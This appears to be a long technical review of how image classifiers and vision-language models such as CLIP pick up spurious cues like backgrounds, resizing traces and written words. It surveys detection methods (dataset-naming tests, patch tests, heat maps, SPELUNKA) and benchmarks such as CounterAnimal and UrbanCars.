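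The quality of a list is also difficult to measure. Developers mostly find risks through trial and error and group discussion, and only human experts can judge whether a list is good enough. As a starting point for discussion, AIST points to a NASA procedure that combines a standard list of 26 general hazards with records of earlier systems and the engineers' own knowledge. Many of these hazards concern mechanical systems that operate outdoors, so the list is of little use for identifying variations such as typeface. AIST hopes that each field will eventually compile its own standard list. A list for character recognition could already include typeface, national forms of handwriting, ink, contrast and the place where the samples come from.

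There is less evidence on whether this work prevents failures. *AIモジュールの開発における安全品質管理方法* (難波, 岡本 and colleagues, 2024) presents assessment sheets that guide developers through the guideline. The team reports that the sheets help clarify requirements, identify problems and explain a product's quality to others, but their summary gives no measurement of errors avoided. The team works at AIST and Panasonic, so this is not an independent evaluation. The examples in the *Reference Guide* cannot show whether the work prevents failures either, because the systems are fictional.

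Earlier failures give a rough idea of what a list might have caught. Asking where the data came from should bring up the different locations of the camera traps and the different hospitals behind the pneumonia X-rays. Results were better for COVID-19 collections assembled by medical professionals, which is consistent with the idea that knowledge of the field helps. But a list of attributes for horses would be unlikely to include text in the lower left corner, such as the photographer's tag on the horse pictures.

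Such judgements benefit from hindsight, since it is easy to see where a variation belonged on the list once it is known. A fairer test would be to give several teams the same task, ask only some of them to follow the scheme, and compare their models on images with variations that none of the teams knew about.

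## Searching for variations that nobody listed, 2011 to 2026

Developers can also search for variations that are missing from a list like AIST's. Some methods examine only the data, to find which features predict an image's label or source. Others examine a trained model, to find what its outputs depend on.

### Guessing which collection an image came from

*Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) introduced a test called "Name That Dataset", in which a classifier predicts which dataset an image came from. If all the datasets were fair samples of the same visual world, its accuracy would be no better than chance. Accuracy above chance means that the datasets differ, even if nobody knows how.

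"Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias" (2011) trained simple classifiers to identify which of 12 well-known collections an image came from, using 1,000 images from each collection for training and 300 others from each for testing. The best classifier was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing, and accuracy was still rising as training images were added.

Part of this is unsurprising, since some of the collections favoured city scenes and others single objects. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test using only cars, cropped from the pictures in five collections. Accuracy was 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. One collection mostly showed cars from the side, another had many racing cars, and a third had unusual camera angles.

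Such differences affect recognition. The researchers trained car classifiers on six collections and measured average precision, which is higher when a classifier ranks pictures with a car above those without. The average score was 53.4% on test images from the collection used for training and 27.5% on images from the others. Scores fell only from 35.2% to 32.6% for classifiers trained on PASCAL, but from 96.9% to 26.7% for those trained on Caltech 101.

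A difference between collections becomes a shortcut only if the collections also differ in their labels, as the hospitals behind the pneumonia X-rays did. The network trained to identify the hospital was in effect doing the "Name That Dataset" test. Developers who combine several sources can run the same test before training and compare how the labels are divided among the sources.

Modern collections are far larger and supposedly more varied. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test with three of them: YFCC, which comes from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and CC and DataComp, which contain pictures with text from the wider web. They trained a network on a million images from each and tested it on 10,000 others from each. It identified the source collection correctly 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine learning researchers,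 who could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

To check whether memorisation explained the result, Liu and He randomly drew three sets of images from YFCC alone and trained a network to tell them apart. If there were not too many training images, the network could memorise which set each belonged to. Its accuracy on new images was still about 33%, as expected from guessing among three sets that do not differ systematically.

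### Whether content or resizing gives the collection away

High accuracy on this test doesn't reveal which differences the classifier uses. Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, investigated this by removing most of the information from the same three collections and training a new classifier on what was left:

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
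|---|---|
| Original image | 82.0% |
| Only the fine detail, in grey | 79.2% |
| Outlines of the objects | 73.2% |
| Map showing the kind of object or surface at each point | 69.8% |
| Description of a paragraph | 66.1% |
| Description of one sentence | 63.8% |
| All the pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| Average colour | 48.5% |
| Nothing (guessing) | 33.3% |

Even the average colour helps tell the collections apart, mainly because the YFCC photographs are darker. The percentages aren't shares of a total, because the same difference between collections can appear in several rows. A collection with many product pictures, for instance, will have different outlines, descriptions and colours.

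Liu and He considered whether the network was using traces of image processing, such as compression, instead of content. They distorted both the training and the test images to destroy such traces. They tried two levels each of blur and noise, and accuracy was still 78.1% with the stronger blur and 75.1% with the stronger noise. They concluded that processing traces were not the main cause of the network's accuracy.

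Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, disagree. They noticed that one of Liu and He's networks had only 7,000 weights, yet scored 72.4%, far more than the researchers who took the test. Such a small network seemed unlikely to understand the pictures better than people did. Saleknia and Sabokrou found that the original images in each collection had characteristic sizes. Training normally resizes all images to the same dimensions, but shrinking a large photograph leaves different traces in neighbouring pixels from shrinking a small one. Networks could tell the collections apart even when Saleknia and Sabokrou used computer-generated images without meaningful content.

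Their alternative test first passes each image through DINOv2, whose training makes it less sensitive to resizing. A clustering program then divides the images into as many groups as there are collections, without using labels for where each image came from. The groups matched the collections barely better than chance, and Saleknia and Sabokrou conclude that the supervised test greatly overstates how much the collections differ in content.

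However, clustering can miss real differences. Suppose two collections each contain equal numbers of animals and vehicles, but one has only summer pictures and the other only winter pictures. A program that forms two groups may separate animals from vehicles and so match the collections at chance level, although the season would identify each image's collection. In Zeng and colleagues' experiment, a classifier that read only descriptions of the images was right 63.8% of the time, which also suggests that the collections differ in content. The descriptions contain no resizing traces, though blurring in the pictures might have affected the wording. Content and resizing probably both help identify the collection, and the 84.7% figure doesn't show how much each contributes.

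The resizing traces are a useful discovery for developers looking for irrelevant variations, because few people would think of listing an image's original size. If most pictures of one class came from small web images and those of the other classes came from modern cameras, a network could use the traces as a shortcut.

### Classifying patches of blank background

Another test looks for clues to the label within a single collection. Model and Shamir (2015), in *Comparison of dataset bias in object recognition benchmarks*, cut a patch of 20 by 20 pixels out of each image, too small for a person to recognise the object. They then trained a classifier to predict the label from the patch alone. It reduced each patch to 2,885 measurements, kept the most informative 15% and compared the patch with those in the training set. These are the results for patches from the centre of the image:

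| Collection | Chance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PASCAL | 5.3% | 7.6% |
| SUN2012 | 2.6% | 7.2% |
| ImageNet | 0.15% | 0.69% |
| Caltech 101 | 1% | 4.5% |
| MSRCORID | 5% | 21.6% |
| Fifteen Scenes | 6.7% | 27.5% |
| NEC Animals | 1.7% | 33.7% |
| COIL-100 | 1% | 70.6% |
| COIL-20 | 5% | 81.1% |

The bottom three collections come from controlled settings, which might be expected to have fewer irrelevant differences. The COIL figures are poor evidence of a background clue because those images have no background. A central patch usually shows part of the object, and a white cup differs from a dark toy even at that size. COIL-20 also contains a view of each object at every five degrees of rotation, so a random split puts nearly identical views in the training and test sets.

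The evidence from NEC Animals is stronger because its images do have a background, which looks the same in all of them. Model and Shamir took patches from the bottom right corner, which contained no part of the animal. Accuracy was still about 33.7%, and it rose to 45.5% with corner patches of 200 by 200 pixels, so something other than the animal must indicate the label.

Model and Shamir suspect that the photographers took all the pictures of an object in one session. Slight changes in lighting or camera temperature would then distinguish the classes, much as the bubbles distinguished Dietterich's insects. They recommend photographing the classes in random order, or taking training and test pictures in separate sessions.

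They also checked whether the patches might contain real information about objects that is invisible to people. A classifier trained to tell cars from animals was right for 62.7% to 72.6% of patches from the collection it had trained on. On patches from three other collections it scored between 48.4% and 52.1%, where guessing gives 50%, so what it had learned was specific to one collection.

In the ImageNet test, the classifier identified the correct class from about 57 of 8,268 patches, compared with the 12 expected from guessing. The effect is real, but patches from which the class can be identified so rarely are poor clues for a network that sees the whole picture.

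A result close to chance can also be misleading, because the test only checks the parts of the image from which the patches come. PASCAL did best in this comparison, yet the PASCAL series included the horses with the photographer's tag. A patch from the centre can't contain a tag in the lower left corner, and a small patch from a random place rarely will.

### Telling context from background noise

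If a corner patch of an ordinary photograph predicts the label, the classifier may be using context, such as sky or grass, which is sometimes legitimate, or noise from the camera, which is not. Erukude (2024) tries to separate the two in *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms*, a thesis posted online in 2025.

It also tests scrambling, in which a program cuts each image into square tiles and rearranges them at random, and a network learns to classify the results. This method can be used on images without a blank corner, but it doesn't separate context from noise. Even when each tile is a single pixel, the colours remain, so an aeroplane picture still contains plenty of sky blue. On a set of seven kinds of natural image, the network correctly classified 40.5% of the images with all their pixels shuffled, compared with 14.3% for guessing.

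A wavelet transform was more informative. In its simplest form, the Haar wavelet, it replaces two neighbouring values $a$ and $b$ with

$$\frac{a+b}{2}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{a-b}{2}$$

For example, neighbouring pixels of 100 and 104 become an average of 102 and a difference of −2 between the first pixel and that average. The program does this along the rows and columns, which separates faint local differences from the broad shapes and may make those differences easier for a network to find. Erukude trained the same kind of network on six collections before and after this step. The corner patches were again 20 by 20 pixels.

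| Collection | Chance | Whole image, before | Whole image, after | Corner patch, before | Corner patch, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) | 10% | 59% | 50% | 17% | 13% |
| Natural images | 14.3% | 85% | 72.8% | 27.6% | 24.5% |
| Lung scans | 25% | 70% | 69% | 44% | 56% |
| COIL-20 | 5% | 100% | 100% | 27.8% | 31.4% |
| Yale Faces | 6.7% | 70% | 80% | 17.7% | 16% |
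| Caltech 20 | 5% | 36.6% | 35% | 12.7% | 12.5% |

Accuracy fell for the two collections of natural photographs but mostly held steady or rose for the lung scans, COIL-20 and Yale Faces. Erukude takes a fall as a sign of context and a steady or higher result as a sign of hidden noise from how people took the pictures. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, gave a similar pattern for whole images but lowered accuracy in all six collections for corner patches.

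The evidence for this promising idea is thin. The Yale Faces test set has only 90 images, so the rise from 70% to 80% amounts to nine images. Accuracy on COIL-20 was already 100%, so it couldn't rise. The clearest change is in the corner patches of the lung scans, where about 27 more of the 224 test images were classified correctly after the transform. A better test would add known noise to some collections and known context to others, then check whether the method can distinguish them.

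The chance levels in the table also assume classes of equal size. If 40% of the test images belonged to one of four classes, a classifier could score 40% by always choosing that class. When classes are uneven, the better baseline for a patch test is the largest class's share of the test images.

### Heat maps and how to group them

Tests on the data can show that a clue exists, but not whether a particular model uses it. A heat map is the most common way to look. One kind, the class activation map, takes advantage of the way a convolutional network keeps track of position. The last convolutional layer produces a grid for each feature, showing how strongly the feature responds in each part of the image. The map for class $c$ adds up these grids:

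$$M_c(x,y)=\sum_k w_k^c\,A_k(x,y)$$

Here $A_k(x,y)$ is the response of feature $k$ at position $(x,y)$, and $w_k^c$ is the weight of that feature in the score for class $c$. If a feature that responds to wheels has a value of 5 in the lower left and a weight of 2 for "car", it adds 10 to the map there.

Erukude describes a study of COVID-19 X-rays that made such maps for 12 well-known networks and one custom network. In the examples shown, the networks had classified the images correctly, but the maps seldom concentrated on the lungs, and some marked printed text.

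A heat map shows which part of an image the network relied on, but not which property of that part it used. Zeng and colleagues made heat maps for the network that had learned to name an image's collection, and in one picture the map highlighted a herd of elephants. This suggests that the network recognised the subject. But the pixels showing the elephants would contain any resizing traces of the kind Saleknia and Sabokrou describe, and the map would look the same if the network relied on those. A property of the whole image, such as slightly darker ink, has no particular location to highlight.

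Checking thousands of maps by eye is also slow and unreliable. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore had a program shrink all the maps for a class to the same size and group those that highlighted similar positions, so that a person only had to look at a few examples from each group. This is how they found the padding on the aeroplane pictures. The method suited the padding because it was always at the edge. If a logo appeared in a different place in each picture, the maps highlighting it could be scattered over many groups.

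### Searching the errors and reviewing the features

Other methods begin with the images a model gets wrong. Eyuboglu and colleagues presented one, Domino, in 2022. According to *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), Domino finds groups of images on which a classifier does poorly, then describes each group in words. It uses a model that represents pictures and phrases as lists of numbers that can be compared. If the numbers for a group of misclassified cow images are close to those for the phrase "a cow on a beach", that phrase becomes the group's description.

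This gives developers something they can act on, but it requires labelled images and enough errors to form a group. An error search can only find a shortcut if the test images include some where the shortcut fails. In the invented example with two typefaces, a random fifth of the data would contain only about ten such images. The tagged horses would be even harder to find, because the tag helped the classifier answer correctly.

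Reviewers can find spurious features by inspecting what a network has learned, without starting from its errors. Neuhaus and colleagues did this for ImageNet in 2023. They broke down the features behind each class into components, and people looked at the images that activated each component most strongly. If a component for "hummingbird" responded to bird feeders, a reviewer could mark it as spurious. The researchers then confirmed that the network could still predict the class for pictures that contained the spurious feature but not the object.

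That last step matters because a component can respond to feeders without having much influence on the answer. The method's main drawback is the human time it takes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so reviewing even ten components for each would take 10,000 decisions.

### How SPELUNKA works

Vision-language models often have to sort pictures by how well they fit a written query, as in an image search. For a query such as "good person" there are no correct answers, so nobody can count errors. SPELUNKA, the method that Parent and colleagues propose, looks for associations by examining what the model puts at the top:

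1. The user chooses a collection of pictures of one concept, such as people. The experiments used up to 2,000 pictures for each concept.
2. A captioning model describes every picture.
3. A language model extracts objects and descriptions from each caption, in terms of at most two words, such as "plaid shirt" or "white background". Parent and colleagues call these entities.
4. A clustering program merges entities with the same meaning, such as "tv" and "television". Entities that occur fewer than ten times drop out.
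5. The program builds a table with a row for each picture and a column for each entity, and enters a 1 wherever the caption mentions the entity and a 0 elsewhere.
6. The model under examination scores every picture for the query. For each entity, the program compares its share of the top-scoring pictures with its share of the whole collection.

The result for an entity $e$ is the difference between the two shares:

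$$\Delta(e)=p_{\text{top}}(e)-p_{\text{all}}(e)$$

Suppose 30% of all captions mention a smile, but 45% of those for the 100 top-scoring pictures do. The difference is 15 percentage points, so the model tends to give pictures of smiling people higher scores for this query. To judge whether a difference could be due to chance, the program repeats the calculation on 1,000 random samples of the pictures. It reports the entity if the middle 95% of the results lie on the same side of zero. The published charts normally also leave out differences below five points.

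If a search covers 200 entities that have no real association with the query, about ten will pass a 95% test by chance. The five-point minimum will remove some of these, but a person should still treat a long list of small differences with caution.

### Whether mistakes in the captions matter

A captioning model makes mistakes and may have biases of its own. Parent and colleagues show that this need not reverse the result. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that a caption mentions an entity that is in the picture, and $\beta$ the probability that it mentions one that isn't. On average the measured difference is then

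$$\Delta_{\text{measured}}=(\alpha-\beta)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}$$

If the captions mention a smile in 70% of the pictures that have one ($\alpha$) and 10% of those that don't ($\beta$), a true difference of 15 percentage points shrinks to 9. The measured difference keeps its direction as long as $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$.

This argument assumes that the captions are equally reliable for the top-scoring pictures and the rest. A search for "person" might favour large, clear faces, on which a smile is easier to see. Suppose that 30% of the people are smiling in both the top pictures and the full collection, but the captions mention 90% of the smiles in the top pictures and only 70% in the full collection. If the captions also invent smiles for 10% of the people who aren't smiling, they would show 34% smiling at the top and 28% overall. The program could then report a six-point preference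 that doesn't exist.

Parent and colleagues also derive a guarantee for single results, but it is too weak to support claims about small differences. With 2,000 pictures, 100 of them at the top, and 95% certainty, random error could still be as large as about 15 points. The repeated sampling is therefore the more useful check in practice.

### What SPELUNKA found

On FairFace, a collection of portraits, the model AIMv2 ranked smiling people higher for the query "good". For the query "person", 20 entities were significantly more or less common among the highest-ranked pictures than in the whole collection, by more than five points, in at least one of the models tested. For AIMv2, "Asian woman" was 18.7 points more common, "Asian man" 16.9 points and "smiling" 12.3 points.

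The researchers repeated the query on UTKFace, another collection of faces, to find out whether such preferences belong to the model or only to one set of pictures. The difference had the same direction in 14 of the 15 combinations of entity and model they compared, but its size often changed. For example, one model's preference for "shirt" fell from 6.1 points to 0.4.

In the most convincing check, the researchers planted a variation. They took photographs of televisions from homes around the world and turned a random half grey. They then had a widely used version of CLIP rank the pictures for the query "expensive". SPELUNKA identified "black-and-white" as the entity with the largest difference, since none of the 20 top-scoring pictures was grey. If colour had no influence, the chance of this would be about one in a million. After the researchers removed the black-and-white direction from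 the query's list of numbers, grey pictures appeared at the top about as often as in the whole collection.

The check on Waterbirds is less informative. SPELUNKA extracted words such as "water", "ocean", "trees" and "forest" from the test pictures, which shows that it can identify the backgrounds but not that the backgrounds change how a model ranks a bird.

Parent and colleagues also compared SPELUNKA with earlier methods that they had adapted to image search. They used each method's findings to predict which pictures a model would place in its top 5%, and scored the predictions by AUC. With 16 entities, SPELUNKA averaged 0.93 over six queries. For jewellery it reached 0.93, compared with 0.80 for the best alternative, but with only two entities it scored 0.56, compared with 0.63.

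A high score here means that the entities are closely related to the query, but that relation may be legitimate. For example, a model's ranking for "jewelry" would also be easy to predict from "bracelet" and "necklace", and those associations aren't spurious.

### What each method can miss

Each method needs different material and leaves different gaps:

| Method | What it needs | What it can miss |
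|---|---|---|
| Naming the collection | Images from several sources | Anything that all the sources share |
| Blank patches | Labelled images | Clues outside the patches |
| Heat maps | A trained model and its images | Which property the model used, and properties of the whole image |
| Grouped heat maps | Many images of each class | Clues that change position |
| Error search | Labelled images that include failures | Shortcuts that also work on the test images |
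| Feature review | A trained model and many hours of human work | Features that reviewers can't recognise |
| SPELUNKA | Pictures of one concept and a query | Anything the captions leave out |

SPELUNKA's results are in words, which makes them easy to read but limits what it can find. It identified the grey televisions because a caption can easily mention that a picture is black and white. A caption is unlikely to mention that the ink in a manuscript is slightly lighter than usual, that a file has been heavily compressed, or that a digit sits half a pixel from the centre. In Zeng and colleagues' experiment, classifiers identified which collection an image came from with 82.0% accuracy using the original images, but only 66.1% using even the long descriptions. The classifiers were of different kinds, so the gap is only a rough indication of how much a description can leave out.

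Patch tests and collection tests, by contrast, can detect a clue that nobody can see or name, but the developers must then work out what it is. A sensible search would use both kinds. If a corner patch predicts the label but no caption explains why, the developers should look at how they took and processed the pictures.

Heat maps are a weaker safeguard than they appear, because a reviewer has to recognise the problem in them. Parent and colleagues cite a 2022 paper in which Adebayo and colleagues argue that such explanations may not reveal a spurious correlation that the investigator doesn't already know about. A reviewer who suspects that a network relies on snow will notice when a map highlights snow, but a map that highlights an animal's outline may seem reassuring even if the network is using a trace left by the cutting program.

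### Deciding whether an association is irrelevant

None of these methods can decide whether an association is a fault. SPELUNKA measures only how often an entity appears, and Parent and colleagues say that it can't replace human judgement where the stakes are high. For example, they used pictures of happy people to check the method. A model should use a smile as evidence for the query "happy", but a smile is irrelevant to the query "good person". The differences in how often smiles appear could be equally large for both queries, so no threshold can separate the two cases.

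Whether other findings count as errors depends on what the product is for. A search engine that favours colour pictures for "expensive television" may be using reasonable evidence, because an old black-and-white photograph probably shows an old television. In the experiment this was an error, because the researchers had chosen the grey pictures at random and the televisions in them were no cheaper. Someone who saw only the list of entities could not tell these situations apart.

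A person therefore has to check whether the model uses each newly found variation, and whether it should. Changing only that variation in a set of images, as the researchers did with the televisions, can show whether the model uses it. Deciding whether the model should use it requires someone who knows the task, preferably with examples from the place where the model will be used. If the variation is irrelevant, the developers can add it to their list, collect the missing combinations and measure accuracy separately for each group.

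## Backgrounds and fonts in vision-language models, 2021 to 2026

Most of the models described so far learned a fixed set of labels from hand-labelled images. Since 2021, many developers have started from a vision-language model that another organisation trained on hundreds of millions of web pictures and their captions. Developers can give such a model new labels in ordinary words and use it without further training. If it makes a spurious distinction, the cause is usually in training data they did not choose.

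### Classifying from a written prompt

OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, is the best-known model of this kind. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a vector, or list of numbers. OpenAI trained it on 400 million captioned pictures, adjusting both encoders so that each picture's vector became similar to that of its own caption and less similar to those of other captions.

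To classify a photograph $x$, a user writes a prompt $t_c$ for each label $c$, such as "a photo of a cow". The program then picks the label whose prompt has the most similar vector:

$$f(x)=\arg\max_{c}\ \text{sim}\big(\phi_I(x),\,\phi_T(t_c)\big)$$

Here $\phi_I$ is the image encoder, $\phi_T$ is the text encoder, and sim is the cosine similarity, which for vectors of length 1 is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. Researchers call the method zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the task.

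In an invented example, each vector has only two numbers. The first is positive for a cow's shape and negative for a seal's, and the second is positive for grass and negative for water. A photograph of a cow on a beach has the vector (0.6, −0.8).

| Vector for "a photo of a cow" | Vector for "a photo of a seal" | Similarity to "cow" | Similarity to "seal" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.6, −0.8) | −0.28 | 0.28 | Seal |
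| (0.96, 0.28) | (−0.96, −0.28) | 0.35 | −0.35 | Cow |

Both rows use the same photograph. In the first row, the model answers "seal" because its text encoder has linked the word "cow" strongly to grass. A shortcut can therefore be in the vectors for words as well as the vectors for images.

Many researchers expected training on web data to remove shortcuts, because a collection of 400 million pictures contains some cows on beaches, along with drawings, toys and statues of cows. CLIP also did far better than earlier models on altered versions of ImageNet, such as a set of sketches. Similar pictures in its training data explained only a small part of this success. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) removed the pictures most similar to the test pictures from a web collection before training. The largest relative losses in accuracy were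 11% on the sketches and 6% on another altered set.

However, a larger collection may have the same proportions as a smaller one. If most web pictures of cows show pastures, cows and grass will still be correlated in a billion of them. Sarridis and colleagues add that zero-shot classification has no task-specific training stage at which developers could correct for such a correlation.

*Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested CLIP on Waterbirds and found it less accurate when the background didn't match the bird. CLIP correctly classified 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land, and 99.1% of landbirds on land but 90.5% on water. In a later comparison of unlearning methods, CLIP scored only 44.9% on its worst group, probably because the comparison used a different version of CLIP or different prompts.

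### Written words that override the object

CLIP also responds to words that appear in a picture. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found individual units in its image encoder that respond to a subject in several forms. One responds to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the written word "spider".

OpenAI's researchers suspected that writing in an image could change CLIP's answer. For a photograph of a chihuahua, the most probable label was "Chihuahua", at 17.5%. After they wrote "pizza" across the picture eight times, "pizza" had a probability of 83.7% and "Chihuahua" 1.5%. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* describes a simpler case from the same research, in which CLIP mistook an apple for an iPod because of a handwritten note that read "iPod".

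To measure how often this works, Goh and colleagues added words to 1,000 ImageNet photographs, always in the same eight places. They used a simple classifier trained on CLIP's features, which had correctly labeled 74.2% of the unaltered photographs.

| Word added | New label intended | Pixels changed | Photographs given the new label |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | Waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
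| shark | Great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | Piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The researchers had searched for words that worked well, so these success rates are not typical. Words and symbols other than the label names could also work, because CLIP had learned to associate dollar signs with piggy banks and "meow" with cats.

Writing in an image is often good evidence of what the image shows. The word on a jar usually names its contents, so reading it helps a model match web pictures with their captions. This correlation fails when someone puts a misleading note on an apple, which must be rare in the training data.

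*From What to How* (2025) identifies four recurring causes of failure in CLIP: writing in the image, words with two meanings (such as "crane"), compound names (such as "Egyptian cat") and spurious visual correlations. More detailed prompts made the models more robust, particularly against misleading writing. CLIP handled spurious visual correlations better than ordinary classifiers, but handled ambiguous words and writing significantly worse.

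### Animals in usual and unusual surroundings

Tests based on ImageNet may flatter CLIP, because researchers designed them around the weaknesses of models trained on ImageNet. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, therefore built a test around CLIP's own weaknesses, called CounterAnimal. It uses ordinary photographs, which avoids the problems of pasting:

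1. They collected 300 to 800 recent photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a website where people share sightings of wildlife.
2. They discarded unclear photographs and recorded the background of the others, such as snow, grass or sky.
3. They had one version of CLIP classify the photographs, choosing among the 1,000 ImageNet labels.
4. They kept the animals for which accuracy varied by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. The background with the highest accuracy became the "easy" group and the one with the lowest became the "hard" group.

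The resulting dataset has 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The version of CLIP used for the selection recognised 97.62% of polar bears on snow and 70.91% of those on grass. It recognised 87.76% of vultures in the sky and 41.84% of those in trees.

The table compares some of the models. ViT stands for vision transformer. The letters B, L and bigG mark increasing sizes, and the number after the slash is the width in pixels of the patches the network divides an image into. LAION-400M and LAION-2B are loosely filtered web collections of about 400 million and 2 billion image-text pairs, while DFN-2B is more carefully selected.

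| Network | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (used for the selection) | LAION-400M | 67.13% | 36.95% | 30.18 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.11% | 52.17% | 20.94 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.18% | 53.18% | 20.00 |
| ViT-B/16 | DFN-2B | 85.03% | 70.61% | 14.42 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.23% | 66.27% | 15.96 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.57% | 76.96% | 10.61 |
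| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet, with labels | 84.97% | 74.98% | 9.99 |

Every CLIP model did worse on the hard group, so the result does not depend on the version used to select the photographs. That version had the largest drop, partly because of the selection. With an average of about 159 easy and 132 hard photographs per animal, a five-point difference for one animal can easily arise by chance. If some hard photographs are hard for other reasons, such as poor light, they will also lower the accuracy of other models.

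Wang and colleagues concluded that models trained on ImageNet are more robust to these backgrounds than CLIP. Two of the ViT-B/16 networks can be compared fairly because they are almost equally accurate on the easy group. Accuracy drops by 14.42 points for the one trained on DFN-2B and by 9.99 for the one trained on ImageNet. But this test was built from CLIP's errors, which favours other kinds of model. Tests built from ImageNet models' errors favour CLIP in the same way.

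The larger CLIP models had smaller drops in accuracy, while training on five times as much LAION data hardly helped ViT-B/16. Among models trained on LAION-2B, the change of surroundings raised the error rate of ViT-B/16 from 26.8% to 46.8%, a factor of 1.75, and that of ViT-bigG/14 from 12.4% to 23.0%, a factor of 1.85. The larger network therefore made about half as many errors in both groups, but its errors increased by a similar factor. Wang and colleagues also compared the models after allowing for their different accuracies on the easy group, and their conclusions did not change.

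### Whether the background causes the drop

CounterAnimal compares photographs of different individual animals, so more than the background may differ. For example, a vulture in the sky has its wings spread, while one in a tree is perched and perhaps half hidden by leaves.

*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) isolated the object before classification. For some models, the gaps it measured were consistently larger than 5%, and the paper argues that reliance on the background cannot be the only cause of the gaps Wang and colleagues had reported for those models. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes much of the drop to viewpoint, the animal's size in the picture and confusion between similar species. It introduces a test that places 33 kinds of animal, vehicle and other object against the same range of backgrounds, including water, snow, forest, desert and indoor scenes.

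These objections weaken CounterAnimal as a measure of how much CLIP relies on backgrounds. They matter less to someone who wants to know whether a model will recognise a vulture in a tree, because the pose and the leaves will also be present when the model is used.

### Why matching captions can produce a shortcut

Wang and colleagues also proved that matching pictures with captions does not by itself protect against shortcuts. In their simplified model, a picture has one relevant feature and one background feature. The relevant feature averages +1 or −1, depending on the label, and varies around that average with a spread of $\sigma$. The background feature averages $+\mu$ or $-\mu$, with a smaller spread of $\tau$. The background fits the label in nearly all the training pictures. If the background signal is strong enough, then with a large training set

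$$\text{error, background contradicts label}\ \ge\ \Phi\!\left(\frac{2\mu-2-\sigma^2}{D}\right)$$

$$\text{accuracy, background fits label}\ \ge\ \Phi\!\left(\frac{2\mu+\sigma^2}{D}\right)$$

where $D=\sqrt{(1+\sigma^2)^2\sigma^2+(2\mu-1)^2\tau^2}$ and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. With $\sigma=1$, $\tau=0.5$ and $\mu=2$, for example, $D$ is 2.5. The model is then right for at least 97.7% of the pictures with a fitting background and wrong for at least 65.5% of those with a contradicting one.

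The proof covers only simple linear encoders and an almost perfect correlation, so it cannot predict error rates for real models. An experiment with weaker correlations is consistent with it. The researchers further trained CLIP on pictures they had made, in which each of nine kinds of object had its own background colour 80% of the time. Training CLIP to match pictures with captions gave no real gain in robustness over ordinary training with labels. Adding the background colour to the captions, which might have helped CLIP separate the colour from the object, did not improve robustness either.

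### 194 models and two misleading cues

In July 2026, Sarridis and colleagues compared 194 public models from 16 families, each with between 63 million and 3.6 billion weights. Their 24 training collections ranged from 13 million to 12.8 billion pictures.

The three tests were ImageNet, CelebA and UrbanCars. ImageNet measured general recognition. CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, has one misleading attribute, gender. UrbanCars has two, because its makers pasted each car onto an urban or rural background and added an urban or rural object, such as a traffic light or a cow. The model has to decide whether the car is an urban type (compact, sports car or sedan) or a country type (truck, jeep or pickup). The two car types, two backgrounds and two kinds of object combine into eight groups.

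For each property of the models, the researchers calculated Spearman's rank correlation with performance. It compares two orders, here from the smallest model to the largest and from the worst score to the best. If the two ranks of model $i$ differ by $d_i$ and there are no ties among the $n$ models, the correlation is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$ is 1 if the two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. If four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 by size and 2, 1, 4, 3 by score, each model's two ranks differ by 1 and $\rho=1-24/60=0.6$.

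| Property of the model | ImageNet, accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Number of patches per image | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.27 |

Larger models were usually better on ImageNet, but size barely predicted worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. ImageNet accuracy predicted it only weakly, with a correlation of 0.27. One SigLIP model scored 83.1% on ImageNet and 86.4% on its worst UrbanCars group, while a much larger CLIP model scored 83.0% and 31.2%. Guessing between the two types of car would give 50%, so the misleading cues pulled the CLIP model towards the wrong answer.

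The correlation of 0.05 depends on the wording of the prompts. The researchers inserted each type of car into "a photo of a … car", which gives odd phrases such as "a photo of a truck car". When they used 80 templates instead, the correlation rose to 0.19, still much weaker than the 0.49 for CelebA and the 0.68 for ImageNet.

### Whether size itself does harm

Large and small models also differ in their training data and design, so Sarridis and colleagues picked out 11 sets of models that differed only in network size. The larger model did better on ImageNet in 25 of the 26 comparisons within these sets, by an average of 2.6 points. On UrbanCars, the larger models' worst-group accuracy was lower by an average of 4.2 points.

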